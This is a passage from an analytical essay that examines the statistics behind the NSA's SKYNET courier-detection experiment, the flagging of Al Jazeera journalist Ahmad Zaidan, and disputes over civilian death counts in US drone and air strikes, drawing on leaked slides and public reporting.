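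Meanwhile, the mean reciprocal rank worsened, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure depends on where the held-out courier phone places when all the phones in a test are ranked by score. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and tenth as 1/10, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these values over all the tests.

Both changes can happen together because the false alarm rate at a 50 per cent miss rate depends on the middle-ranked courier phone, while the mean reciprocal rank depends mostly on the best-ranked ones. Suppose the seven phones first came 2nd, 6th, 30th and 181st, with three more in the thousands. The middle phone has 180 innocent phones above it, so the false alarm rate is 0.18 per cent, and the mean reciprocal rank is about 1/9.9. Suppose that after retraining they came 7th, 8th, 8th and 9th, with the same three far behind. The false alarm rate falls to 0.008 per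 cent, but the mean reciprocal rank also falls, to about 1/14. These ranks are invented, since the analysts did not publish the real ones, but they reproduce both sets of results.

The closing slide lists the 0.008 per cent false alarm rate and a mean reciprocal rank of "~1/10", but no version of the detector achieved both.

### Did the analysts test on their training data?

In early 2016, the technology news site Ars Technica published a widely repeated criticism by Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* quotes him as saying that if the NSA had trained and tested the model on the same records, the agency's assessment of the fit was "completely bullshit". A model tested on its own training examples can succeed by memorising them.

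Ball's charge was conditional, and the condition does not hold for the seven courier phones, because the analysts removed each phone from the training data before trying to find it. Leaving out one example at a time is a normal way to test a model when examples are scarce. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* prints Ball's remark just before describing this procedure, without noting the tension between them.

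The slides give less reason to trust the results for the other records. The analysts trained the forest to tell couriers from 100,000 random selectors and reported results for 100,000 test selectors, but they didn't record whether these were separate groups. If they were the same phones, the forest had already been trained to classify each of them as innocent, and the true false alarm rate would be higher than 0.18 or 0.008 per cent. The analysts could have avoided this, for example by scoring each phone only with trees that weren't trained on it, but the slides don't show whether they did.

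Holding out a phone also doesn't keep its owner out of the training data if another of his phones is among the remaining six, a particular risk with couriers who swap SIM cards. A phone extracted from the reports could also have belonged to one of the known couriers, or even have been the held-out phone itself. The fall in the mean reciprocal rank is evidence against widespread duplication of this kind, because a forest trained on the held-out phones should have ranked them at or near the top.

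The analysts also reused the seven phones to compare six versions of the detector, four centroids and two random forests, but put only one of the forests in their table. If they picked it because it did best, its score partly reflects luck with those seven phones. Testing the chosen version on new examples would normally address this, but they had none left.

Ball's verdict was milder. He told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. The slides are much more consistent with this criticism than with the charge that the NSA tested the algorithm on its training data.

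### What seven phones can establish

The analysts set the 50 per cent miss rate themselves, by moving the threshold until half of their own examples of couriers were above it. The rate therefore doesn't show whether the same threshold would catch half of all the other couriers.

Suppose the seven were a random sample of all courier phones, and the analysts set the threshold at the middle phone's score. By the standard theory of ranked samples, there would be a 95 per cent chance that the detector missed between 18 and 82 per cent of all courier phones.

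The seven were not a random sample either, because they were couriers the United States already knew about. A courier who left his phone at home or lent it to a cousin would be less likely to become known. More computation on the seven examples can't show how unknown couriers behave. TechRaptor relays Ball's point that real terrorists who differ from the training examples would escape detection.

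The false alarm rate is more reliable, because it is based on 100,000 phones rather than seven. But a rate of 0.008 per cent means only about eight false alarms, and such a small count is uncertain. Even with the threshold fixed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.016 per cent, or between 1,900 and 8,700 false alarms among 55 million phones.

### From error rates to people

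If each selector had one user, the forest would be expected to flag 99,000 innocent phone users out of 55 million at the published false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, and 4,400 at the published rate of 0.008 per cent.

The number of couriers among the flagged people would depend on how many couriers there were in total, which the slides do not give. If there were 100, the better version would flag 50 of them along with the 4,400 others. Its predictive value would be 50 out of 4,450, or about 1 per cent. The table shows the predictive value for other numbers of couriers.

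| Real couriers among 55 million | Couriers found | Predictive value at 0.18% | Predictive value at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

A flagged person would have had close to an even chance of being a courier only if al-Qaeda's leaders had employed thousands of couriers. The uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects this. With 100 couriers and 4,400 false alarms, 0.4 per cent of the people flagged would be couriers if the algorithm found 18 of the 100, and 1.8 per cent if it found 82.

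The random forest would have to flag no more than 50 innocent people in 55 million for half of the people it flagged to be couriers. That is a false alarm rate of less than one in a million, roughly 90 times lower than the best one the NSA reported. A test on 100,000 random phones could not confirm such a rate, because a detector with a rate five times higher would also usually produce no false alarms in the sample.

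*Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) notes that a false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent would be exceptionally good for a spam filter. But spam has a far higher base rate than terrorism. The difficulty of searching for rare targets was well known before 2012. Schneier's 2006 calculation for the United States, in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, assumed 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people, a base rate of one in 300,000. The same difficulty affects much milder uses of data, such as the European Union's screening of air passengers. According to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), that screening would wrongly flag 500,000 people a year even if it were 99.9 per cent accurate.

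People still confuse the false alarm rate, which is the share of innocent people wrongly flagged, with the share of flagged people who are innocent. TechRaptor originally reported that thousands of Pakistanis would be wrongly flagged, then withdrew the figure after a reader objected that the rate should apply only to the people the system had flagged. The correction was wrong, because a false alarm rate applies to all the innocent people searched. If 0.18 per cent were the share of flagged people who were innocent, SKYNET would have been right about 99.82 per cent of the people it flagged, and nothing in the slides suggests that.

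One fair objection to this arithmetic is that an agency with a ranked list need not act on everybody above a fixed threshold. It can look only at the top few hundred names, where the predictive value may be higher. The NSA's analysts did look at the top-ranked names.

### The check against phones already under surveillance

After running the forest on all 55 million phones, the analysts examined the 500 with the highest scores. They didn't know which of these people were couriers, so they counted how many of the phones the NSA had already marked for surveillance. They found 21 of these "tasked selectors", compared with 0.64 expected in a random list of 500. According to a slide's title, this result led them to believe that they were "on the right track".

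The number is far too high to be chance, so the forest had learned to recognise something that also interested the NSA, though not necessarily couriers. An average of 0.64 tasked phones in 500 implies about 70,000 among the 55 million, and those can hardly all have belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. In the visible part of the list, The Intercept found people supposedly linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and somebody described only as a "Sikh Extremist", all of whom counted in the detector's favour.

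The check was also partly circular. The agency's analysts mark phones for surveillance when their owners' movements and contacts look suspicious, and the forest gave high scores to phones with suspicious movements. Two methods that use the same kind of evidence tend to agree even when both are wrong. The extra training phones made this worse because they came from the NSA's own reports. Adding them raised the number of tasked phones in the top 500 from 5 to 21, but some of that rise may only reflect that the forest had learned what sort of phone the agency writes reports about.

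It seems unlikely that the forest was just finding its training phones again, at least those of the known couriers. If the analysts had forgotten to remove those phones from the 55 million, several should have appeared in the top 100 in the first run, but only one tasked phone did. The analysts' claim of a sevenfold improvement over chance rested entirely on that one phone, and the 46-fold improvement they claimed for the later version rested on six.

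The other 479 phones in the top 500 were not tasked. Most of them could have been false alarms, but the analysts wrote on the next slide that they had found "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns". This treated tasked phones as confirmation of the method and untasked ones as new leads, so no phone could count as an error. A fairer check would have been to investigate the owners of 50 randomly chosen untasked phones by other means and report how many were couriers. The slides contain no such check, though the analysts called their findings preliminary and wrote only that the number of tasked phones was "hopefully indicative" of good performance.

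The NSA's own measurements give some reason to doubt that the top 500 contained many couriers. If any of the seven held-out phones had ranked first in its test, the mean reciprocal rank would have been at least 1/7. The best result was 1/9.9, so at least one random phone outranked the courier's in every test. One phone in 100,000 corresponds to 550 in 55 million, so even the known courier who was easiest to find might have fallen outside the top 500, though a projection from so few phones is rough.

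### Ahmad Zaidan

The slides discuss only one person by name, Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then the Islamabad bureau chief of Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network. The text under his photograph describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera. His phone scored highest among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. His rank among all 55 million is unknown, so the slide does not support the claim in *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* that SKYNET gave him the highest probability of being an al-Qaeda courier.

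SKYNET also did not first bring him to the government's attention. The slide includes his number in a terrorism database of more than a million names, and The Intercept noted that this indicates officials already had a file on him. The presentation contains no evidence for the claim that he belonged to al-Qaeda, and the NSA declined to explain the claim.

Zaidan denied belonging to either organisation. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he described journalists as go-betweens for parties that do not talk to each other, and said he had published all his interviews. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) warned that treating newsgathering as evidence of terrorism would discourage reporting in Pakistan, where journalists routinely interview militants.

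Zaidan's phone probably did behave like a courier's, because he had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received several of bin Laden's recorded messages for broadcast. Letters found in bin Laden's house show that al-Qaeda regarded Zaidan as a journalist it could deal with. In one from August 2010, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary but not to interfere in how it was made. He also worried that the Americans might be tracking journalists, Zaidan in particular, to find al-Qaeda's leaders.

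For this reason, *Declassified and released al-Qa'ida document mentions Al-Jazeera's Ahmed Zaidan* (Sandee, 2015) called Zaidan a "trusted conduit" for al-Qaeda and a legitimate target for US intelligence, while doubting that he belonged to both organisations. Leaving aside whether it is right to spy on reporters, the argument makes sense, because someone who wants to find bin Laden can learn a lot from the movements of a man who meets him. But it supports surveillance, not killing. Zaidan was a correct result if the classifier was meant to find people in touch with al-Qaeda's leaders, but on all the public evidence he was a false alarm if it was meant to find members whom the United States might kill. His score was the same either way, and the phone records could not be used to distinguish a contact from a member.

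The NSA's analysts presented him as a success, apparently because an existing file listed him as a member of al-Qaeda. If the file was wrong, the experiment had reproduced its mistake and the analysts had counted that as confirmation. A reader of the slide could then have taken his high score as further evidence that the file was right.

### Did the scores lead to strikes?

No public document shows that a SKYNET score triggered a drone strike. Ars Technica suggested that the programme might have been used to choose targets, and Zaidan feared that possibility. "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you," he told The Intercept. But the NSA refused to say what it did with the results, and the June 2012 slides describe an unfinished experiment.

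Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins challenged the press accounts on this point in The Guardian. The article also describes it as unlikely that programs like SKYNET selected targets alone. More probably, officials combined metadata analysis with several other sources, as they had in Afghanistan. The companion presentation supports this reading, since the steps it describes are ones for developing a lead. It calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports, and it instructs analysts to look for common contacts and meeting places before comparing the results with known suspects.

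Anwar and Klonowska (2025), in *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects*, state that drones attacked some of the people on the SKYNET list, and they compare SKYNET with Lavender, a targeting system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. For SKYNET, they relied mostly on The Intercept's report, the slides, and papers from Zaidan's lawsuit against the US government. The report and the slides do not show any such attack, and allegations in a lawsuit are not proof of one. Michael Hayden's 2014 remark that "we kill people based on metadata" confirms that phone records contributed to strikes, as they did to the search for bin Laden, but not that this classifier did.

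This rebuttal limits what the experiment can be blamed for, but its error rates still matter. Just Security compares a program's output to an informant's tip, which may also be wrong, and argues that what matters is how much weight people give the output. It adds that such a program could show at most that someone belongs to a suspect network, which does not in itself make that person a lawful target.

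The odds rule from the rifle example shows how strong the later evidence would have to be. With 100 couriers and 4,400 false alarms, the odds that a flagged man is a courier are 1 to 88. To raise those odds to even, an analyst would need further evidence that is 88 times as likely to turn up for a courier as for an innocent man who had also been flagged. To become 95 per cent sure, he would need evidence almost 1,700 times as likely. An intercepted conversation about delivering a letter might be strong enough. Another look at the man's journeys would add very little, because the forest had flagged him based on how he travelled and used his phone.

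## How often did strikes kill people who were not the intended target?

In 2012, US special operations forces were hunting al-Qaeda and Taliban figures in the mountains of northeastern Afghanistan, in a campaign called Operation Haymaker. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* describes classified slides about the campaign that an intelligence source leaked. One table compares airstrikes with ground raids over five months of that year. The last row below is calculated from the military's figures.

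| | Airstrikes | Ground raids |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 19 | 13 |
| People killed | 155 | 2 |
| People captured | not given | 61 |
| Jackpots per mission | 70% | 48% |
| Jackpots as a share of everyone killed or captured | 12% | 21% |

The military measured success as jackpots divided by missions, which gives 70 per cent for the airstrikes. Dividing the 19 jackpots by the 155 dead gives 12 per cent. The table doesn't show whether the 155 include the jackpots. If they do, the strikes killed 136 other people, and if they don't, 155. Either way, almost nine in ten of the dead were not the intended target.

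That figure comes from the campaign's most intense period. Over 14 months, Haymaker airstrikes killed 219 people and achieved about 35 jackpots, equal to 16 per cent of the deaths. If both tables count deaths in the same way, there were 16 jackpots and 64 deaths in the other nine months, or 25 per cent. These percentages are approximate because The Intercept describes the 35 as a minimum in one place and a maximum in another.

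Of the 61 people captured in raids, 48 were also not the intended targets. But soldiers can question a captive and release him if they have made a mistake. The table can't show that raids would have worked equally well in place of the strikes, because commanders may have sent aircraft where the ground was too dangerous for troops.

### Not the target, but not necessarily a civilian

The source of the slides said that every Haymaker mission set out to find one person. These were therefore personality strikes, and the 12 per cent figure doesn't apply to signature strikes. When a crew attacks a group because of how its members behave, everyone in the group is an intended target, so there is no single target whose death would count as a "jackpot". The figure also isn't a predictive value, because nobody had claimed that each of the dead was the man on the list.

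The slides also contain little information about who the others were. A man who died beside a Taliban commander might have been his bodyguard, and so a lawful target, or his cousin. The source thought most were probably men or teenage boys, killed because the intelligence suggested that the target might be among them. US forces recorded them as EKIA (enemy killed in action) by default, so the label doesn't show whether they were combatants. Anywhere from none to more than a hundred of them could have been civilians.

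Even the judgement that a strike had killed its intended target, known as a "jackpot", could be wrong. In October 2012 officers asked permission to kill Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander, and rated their confidence between nine and ten out of ten. A drone crew matched a robed man at a compound to signals linked to Munib, then killed the man. The military's summary listed one enemy dead and the jackpot as "pending". A few days later NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib in an operation the day before. Either NATO gave a misleading account of the drone strike, or the drone had killed someone else.

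A strike can also hit the man on the target list when he should never have been listed. Early in the war, a business rival falsely told the Americans that Haji Matin, a timber trader in Kunar province, was a militant. The Americans bombed his house and killed several of his relatives, but he survived and became a formidable insurgent leader. Anyone who checked later would have found that Matin was a militant, but the attack had helped to make him one.

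A better-known figure comes from a 2014 study by the legal charity Reprieve. According to Woods (2016), the study looked at 41 named men whom the US had tried and failed to kill with drones in Pakistan and Yemen, and estimated that up to 1,147 unidentified people died in those attempts. That is up to about 28 deaths per man, but it isn't an average for all personality strikes, because the study counted failed attempts and so left out men killed on the first attempt.

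### The government's count and the Bureau's

The public argument over strikes in Pakistan and Yemen has mostly been about how many of the dead were civilians. The US government published its first overall figures in July 2016, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*. It reported 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and December 2015, and estimated that they killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. On these figures, non-combatants were between 2 and 5 per cent of the dead.

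The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom that had tracked the strikes since 2010, had recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the same years. In *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016), the Bureau called the minimum totals for all deaths "strikingly similar", at 2,436 in the government's count and 2,753 in its own.

The government may have recorded several hundred civilians as combatants, or it may have missed their deaths altogether. The Bureau's minimum for all deaths was 317 higher than the government's, and its minimum for civilian deaths was 316 higher. Subtracting the civilians leaves 2,373 other deaths in the Bureau's count and 2,372 in the government's. The match is probably a coincidence, but it is consistent with the government having missed those deaths. Only a list of individual strikes could show which explanation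 is right, and the government published one total for seven years and several countries.

Woods, who set up the Bureau's drone project, named two attacks that he believed the official count had left out. In March 2011, the CIA struck a tribal meeting in Pakistan, killing at least 35 civilians. In December 2009, a JSOC cruise missile killed 41 civilians in Yemen, 22 of them children. He wrote that these two attacks killed more civilians than the government admitted for all seven years. The two figures add up to 76, which is above the government's minimum but below its maximum of 116. Still, if the official count did include both attacks, no more than 40 civilians could have died in the other 471 strikes.

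The government gave several reasons for the difference. Its analysts had drone video, intercepted communications and informants, so they might know that a man a newspaper called a civilian belonged to an armed group. The government also said that militants spread false reports. The New Republic's *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People* notes that al-Qaeda and the Taliban have exploited exaggerated civilian tolls and denied their own commanders' deaths, both of which would make strikes look worse. The government added that its non-combatant figure included people it had too little evidence to call combatants.

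These points are reasonable, but reviewers with secret evidence can repeat the mistake that led to the strike. If a crew mistakes a farmer for a fighter and the reviewers see the same video, they can count him as a combatant too. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) describes an airstrike at Deh Bala, Afghanistan, in July 2008 that hit people walking to a wedding. A US spokesman insisted that the missile had struck militants. The military changed its view only after local people found and identified the bodies, and an inquiry confirmed dozens of civilian casualties. The US had far fewer people on the ground in Pakistan who could make such a discovery.

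Officials' earlier statements also give some reason for doubt. In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said there hadn't been "a single collateral death" in the previous ten months. Leaked CIA records listed at least one civilian death that April, according to Reprieve. The Bureau found at least 45 civilian deaths over the same ten months.

### How outsiders counted

Independent organisations had to work mainly from news reports. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also used court papers, leaked documents and its own field research, according to *Our methodology*. In one investigation with The Sunday Times, it interviewed villagers and found that 12 strikes had killed 57 civilians. New America, a Washington think tank, relied on a fixed list of news agencies, Pakistani newspapers and large broadcasters.

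The counting rules mattered as much as the sources. Suppose a missile kills five people, two newspapers call them "militants" and a third calls them "local tribesmen". The Bureau would record 0 to 5 civilians, because the third report left open the possibility that they were civilians. Under the rule that Lawfare quotes, New America would record five militants, because at least two reports used that word and the other was neutral. Over hundreds of strikes, the Bureau's range grows very wide, while New America's count of militants grows based on what people told the newspapers.

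The source for reported deaths was often an anonymous Pakistani official. *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, a Columbia Law School study (Grut and Shah, 2012), found that foreign media could rarely reach the tribal areas and depended on a few local reporters, who sometimes couldn't reach the strike site either. If one reporter found evidence of civilian deaths and three or four others didn't, the international press usually left that evidence out. Witnesses also had reasons to mislead, including fear of local militants.

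Grut and Shah recounted the deaths from every reported strike in Pakistan in 2011, using the articles that the tracking organisations had cited. They found reports of 72 to 155 civilian deaths, and the articles named 52 of those people. The Bureau counted 68 to 157 for the same year. The Long War Journal, an American website that tracks the conflict, counted 30, and New America counted only 3 to 9. New America listed people of unknown status separately, but even including them, its minimum was about 30.

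The recount shows how much the result depended on how people read the same articles. It doesn't establish how many civilians died, and Grut and Shah warned against using it that way. The 52 names are its strongest evidence because someone had at least identified each person, but a name doesn't prove that the person was a civilian.

Lewis and Vavrichek compared the Bureau's and New America's data for a longer period, 2004 to 2013, using the minimum figures. They also tried counting New America's "unknown" dead as civilians.

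| Pakistan, 2004–13 | Bureau | New America | New America, unknown dead counted as civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 383 | 370 | 370 |
| Civilians killed | 416 | 258 | 456 |
| Strikes that killed civilians | 75 | 32 | 75 |
| Share of strikes that killed civilians | 20% | 9% | 20% |

With this change, the two sources agree closely. Lewis and Vavrichek justified the change by the legal rule that a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. Just Security objected that the rule covers whom soldiers may attack, not how to count the dead, and that the 198 unknown people were very unlikely to all be civilians. The objection is right, because the presumption protects people before an attack but isn't evidence of who they were. New America's own data support a figure between 258 and 456.

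The agreement is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because both organisations drew on many of the same newspapers, and New America revised a number of its records in August 2012, after the Columbia researchers had sent it their findings. In a separate estimate, Pakistan's government told a United Nations investigator in 2013 that strikes had killed at least 400 civilians and probably 200 more, and that these figures were likely to be underestimates. The government had better access than foreign reporters, but also a political interest in the result.

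*Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data* (Zenko, 2016) averaged the ranges from the three main trackers and estimated that strikes under Bush and Obama killed about 4,660 people, of whom 474, or 10 per cent, were civilians. The average hides the disagreements between the trackers but doesn't resolve them, because all three depended on press reports.

Airwars, a British monitoring group that took over the Bureau's work in 2020, estimated in 2021 that US strikes had killed between 22,679 and 48,308 civilians since the attacks of September 2001. This estimate isn't comparable with the government's 64 to 116, because it covers 91,340 declared strikes by all kinds of aircraft in seven countries, including the wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Responsible Statecraft's *New report post 9/11 US airstrikes killed upwards of 48,000 civilians* (2021) quotes Airwars as saying the range is wide because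 armed forces rarely track the harm they do and leave the job to local communities and civil society.

A narrower Airwars study of US operations in Yemen during Trump's first presidency is more comparable. It drew on thousands of local sources, most of them in Arabic, and found that at least 86 civilians were likely killed, while the military admitted to no more than a dozen. That ratio of about seven to one is close to the ratio between the Bureau's minimum and the government's for the Obama years. The Bureau and the government disagreed even about 2016, a quiet year. Purkiss (2017) reported that the government counted one non-combatant death in 53 strikes that year, while the Bureau counted four to six in 49.

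### Did the strikes become more accurate?

An average over many years hides a large fall in the share of strikes in Pakistan that killed at least one civilian. Before 2008 there were few strikes, and about two-thirds of them killed a civilian, according to the Bureau's data and the adjusted New America data. The share was about a third in 2008 and 2009, about one in seven from 2010, and below 10 per cent in 2013. Just Security complained that the research gave this too little weight, because civilian deaths in Pakistan were close to zero in 2013.

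The fall is too large to dismiss, and it occurred under both counting methods. But the share of strikes that killed a civilian is different from the share of victims who were civilians. The CIA carried out 117 strikes in 2010, by the count given earlier, more than three times as many as in 2008. With that many strikes, total civilian deaths can rise even if each strike is safer for civilians.

The CIA used drones throughout the period, yet the share of strikes that killed civilians fell from two-thirds to less than a tenth. Most of that decline must have come from something other than the type of aircraft, such as the choice of targets, the rules for firing, the crews' experience or better missiles.

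### Drones compared with manned aircraft

Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) who co-wrote *Rethinking the Drone War*, studied classified records of air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that a drone attack was ten times as likely as an attack by a manned aircraft to cause civilian casualties. In May 2013, weeks before this military research emerged, Obama had defended drones by saying that conventional airpower was "far less precise" and likely to cause more civilian casualties (Common Dreams, 2013).

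News reports often turned this into the claim that drones had caused ten times as many civilian casualties. Lewis corrected this in an explanation published in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. He had compared rates per engagement, meaning per use of force against a target. When an engagement did harm civilians, the average number of casualties was about the same for both kinds of aircraft.

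Suppose manned aircraft carry out 1,000 engagements and harm civilians in 10 of them (1 per cent), while drones carry out 60 and harm civilians in 6 (10 per cent). If each harmful engagement kills three civilians, manned aircraft kill 30 and drones kill 18. In this example, drones are ten times as likely to harm civilians in each engagement but kill fewer civilians in total. The real split between manned aircraft and drones may have been similar, since drones released only about 5 or 6 per cent of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan during that period.

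Lewis cautioned that the result was for one country at one time and might not hold elsewhere. Comparing the two kinds of aircraft is also difficult because many manned aircraft attacked targets that a drone had been watching. In the Uruzgan disaster described earlier, helicopters fired the missiles, but much of the error began with a drone crew that misidentified the vehicles. A tally by aircraft would presumably count those deaths under helicopters.

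The full study is classified, so outsiders can't check how Lewis handled such cases or whether drones received harder targets. Carpenter, a political scientist, noted that the study's existence meant the government was withholding an analysis of body counts it had denied keeping. Lewis's public writings suggest that his finding is partly due to drone crews and analysts having little training in how to avoid harming civilians. He also blamed the camera's narrow view. Training can be improved without changing the aircraft, so his finding isn't evidence that drones are inherently worse.

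Michael W. Lewis, a law professor and former Navy flyer who was not involved in the study, defended drones on the grounds that they let lawyers, intelligence officers and senior commanders watch a target before anyone fires, and that they carry smaller weapons than most manned aircraft. A drone crew can also wait when a pilot short of fuel might have to decide quickly. Obama argued more broadly in 2016 that narrowly targeted attacks were the option "least likely to result in the loss of innocent life".

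These advantages reduce harm only if someone uses the extra time to look for reasons not to fire. Harm also depends on the rules about where strikes are allowed. Woods writes that from 2008, international forces in Afghanistan mostly banned airstrikes on buildings and in towns to protect civilians. In Pakistan, more than 60 per cent of CIA strikes hit domestic buildings. The same drone would be much more likely to kill a family under the CIA's policy in Pakistan than under the rules in Afghanistan.

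Even the government's own figures imply a higher death rate than in some conventional air operations, at about one non-combatant killed for every four to seven strikes. In Afghanistan in 2014, international airstrikes killed one civilian for every 11 strikes, according to UN data that Woods cites. Woods thought the drone rate was higher partly because the CIA and JSOC were hunting senior figures, for whom the law of war allows a higher risk to civilians. The comparison is limited because the two campaigns attacked different kinds of targets in different places.

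Obama's argument also depends on the alternative to a drone strike. A strike may well kill fewer civilians than a ground offensive or a large bomb, but it has no such advantage over leaving the target alone. In Haymaker, raids killed far fewer people than airstrikes did. In much of Pakistan's tribal areas, however, a raid would have been politically or physically impossible, so officials there were often choosing between a drone strike and no action.

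### Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto

The January 2015 strike on an al-Qaeda compound shows how both the surveillance and the count can miss civilians. The missiles flattened the house and killed Warren Weinstein, an American aid worker, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian, whom al-Qaeda was holding inside. Hundreds of hours of surveillance had not revealed that they were there.

Longer surveillance helps only if the people inside sometimes come into view. Suppose a hostage had a 1 per cent chance of appearing outside in any hour, independently of the other hours. After 300 hours, the chance that observers had never seen him would be about 5 per cent. If his captors never let him out, the chance would be 100 per cent however long they watched. Al-Qaeda had good reason to keep valuable hostages out of sight, so the CIA probably learned very little about who was inside from each additional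 hour of video. The extra hours may even have made the analysts more confident, since they could say they had watched for weeks and seen no civilians.

This error differed from mistaking a farmer for a fighter, because the CIA would have killed the two hostages even if it had correctly identified every person its cameras recorded. Woods writes that many of the women and children the CIA reportedly killed in Pakistan died in similar circumstances, inside buildings, and that officials have acknowledged few of those deaths.

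Obama apologised for the hostages' deaths, and the government offered their families compensation. The Bureau noted in 2016 that the strike that killed them was the only CIA strike in Pakistan he had discussed publicly. The Bureau had recorded only three civilian deaths there since the end of 2012, and two of them were Weinstein and Lo Porto, whose deaths the White House had announced. The low count may mean that strikes had become much safer, as the earlier decline suggests. But these two victims were Westerners whose governments wanted them back, and a Pakistani family killed in the same house might never have been counted.

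## Why did errors not lead to corrections?

A spam filter improves because people correct it. When somebody moves a wanted message out of the junk folder, the company that runs the filter learns of the error and can retrain the filter on the corrected example. Improving any classifier likewise requires someone to record the decision, find out independently what the right answer was, work out why the two differed, and change the rule.

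In US targeting, each of these steps often failed. The CIA has not published reviews of its strikes in Pakistan, so the best evidence comes from the armed forces, mainly from Afghanistan and the war against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. Many of the military strikes were not signature strikes, but they depended on the same judgement about whether the people or buildings on a screen belonged to the enemy.

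### How the dead became enemies

The Intercept's source for the Haymaker slides described how special operations units labelled the people they killed. If no evidence proved that a dead person was not a military-age male, or was one but not an unlawful combatant, "then there is no question," he said. "They label them EKIA" (enemy killed in action). The slides apply that label to all 155 people killed in five months of airstrikes, of whom at most 19 were the intended targets. The rule doesn't appear in them, so they confirm only part of his account. The special operations command in Afghanistan declined to comment because the campaign was still classified.

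Another slide lists 14 civilian casualty "events" in a year when the task force carried out more than 2,000 missions across Afghanistan. The source called the casualty figure "highly suspect" and said the units "make the numbers themselves", but offered no figure of his own.

If the source is right about the default, the records would look good however many mistakes the units made:

recorded share of civilians = true share of civilians × chance that proof of innocence turns up

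Suppose that 40 of every 100 people killed are civilians, and that proof of this turns up for only one in 20 of them. The record will show two civilians and 98 enemies. If better targeting halves the number of civilians killed, the record will show one civilian. It will also show one if targeting stays the same but troops leave the area and proof turns up for only one civilian in 40. A commander could not tell from the record which change had happened.

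A similar rule reportedly governed the count of deaths from drone strikes outside war zones. In May 2012 The New York Times reported, in a passage quoted by The Intercept (2014), that the Obama administration "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. One official who objected called this "guilt by association" and complained that his colleagues "count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are". Zenko notes that military doctrine does not define "military-age male", and that US forces in Afghanistan sometimes took "fighting-age" to mean anyone from 15 to 70.

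The government denied the rule in 2013, when its published policy for strikes outside war zones stated that not all military-age males near a target "are deemed to be combatants". It repeated the denial in 2016. Airwars suggested that the 2013 text might mark a change of practice, in which case the 2012 report could have been right when it appeared. But the government could presume every man near a target to be a combatant, exempt the few it could prove innocent, and still truthfully say that it did not deem all of them combatants. Its 2016 casualty summary was more informative about doubtful cases, stating that the civilian total included people it had too little evidence to call combatants. If reviewers applied that rule, the presumption had reversed by then, but the government published no individual cases that would let anyone check.

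The boat strikes raise the same problem. Southern Command began them in 2025. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) states that the command found no incident that year in which it had more likely than not harmed civilians, and refers readers to the legal definitions of "civilians" and "combatants". Officials had called the dead "enemy KIA" without knowing their names. If everyone aboard counts as an enemy because the military decided to attack the boat, no boat strike can be recorded as a mistake.

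### The casualty files

In Iraq and Syria, the military did have a procedure for finding its mistakes. From about 2014 it used credibility assessments, which were quicker than formal investigations. A report of civilian harm might come from a pilot, an analyst, a charity, a journalist or a social media post. Reviewers checked whether the US-led coalition had struck the reported place at the reported time, and if it had, they looked at video and other records. They called the report "credible" if they thought the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians, and "noncredible" otherwise. A commander could then order a fuller investigation.

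The New York Times obtained 1,311 of these assessments through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits. They cover strikes between September 2014 and January 2018 and fill more than 5,400 pages. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed them together, which military officials admitted they had not done.

| What the files contain | Number |
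|---|---|
| Assessments known to exist | at least 2,866 |
| Assessments obtained | 1,311 |
| Reports found credible | 216 |
| Credible cases in which reviewers recommended a full investigation | under 12%, so at most 25 |
| Cases in which investigators interviewed witnesses or survivors | 2 |
| Cases in which investigators visited the site | 1 |
| Cases with a "possible violation" of the rules of engagement | 1 |
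| Findings of wrongdoing or disciplinary action | 0 |

The military found about one report in six credible. The Times has less than half of the files, and they are not a random sample, so the proportion among the rest may differ.

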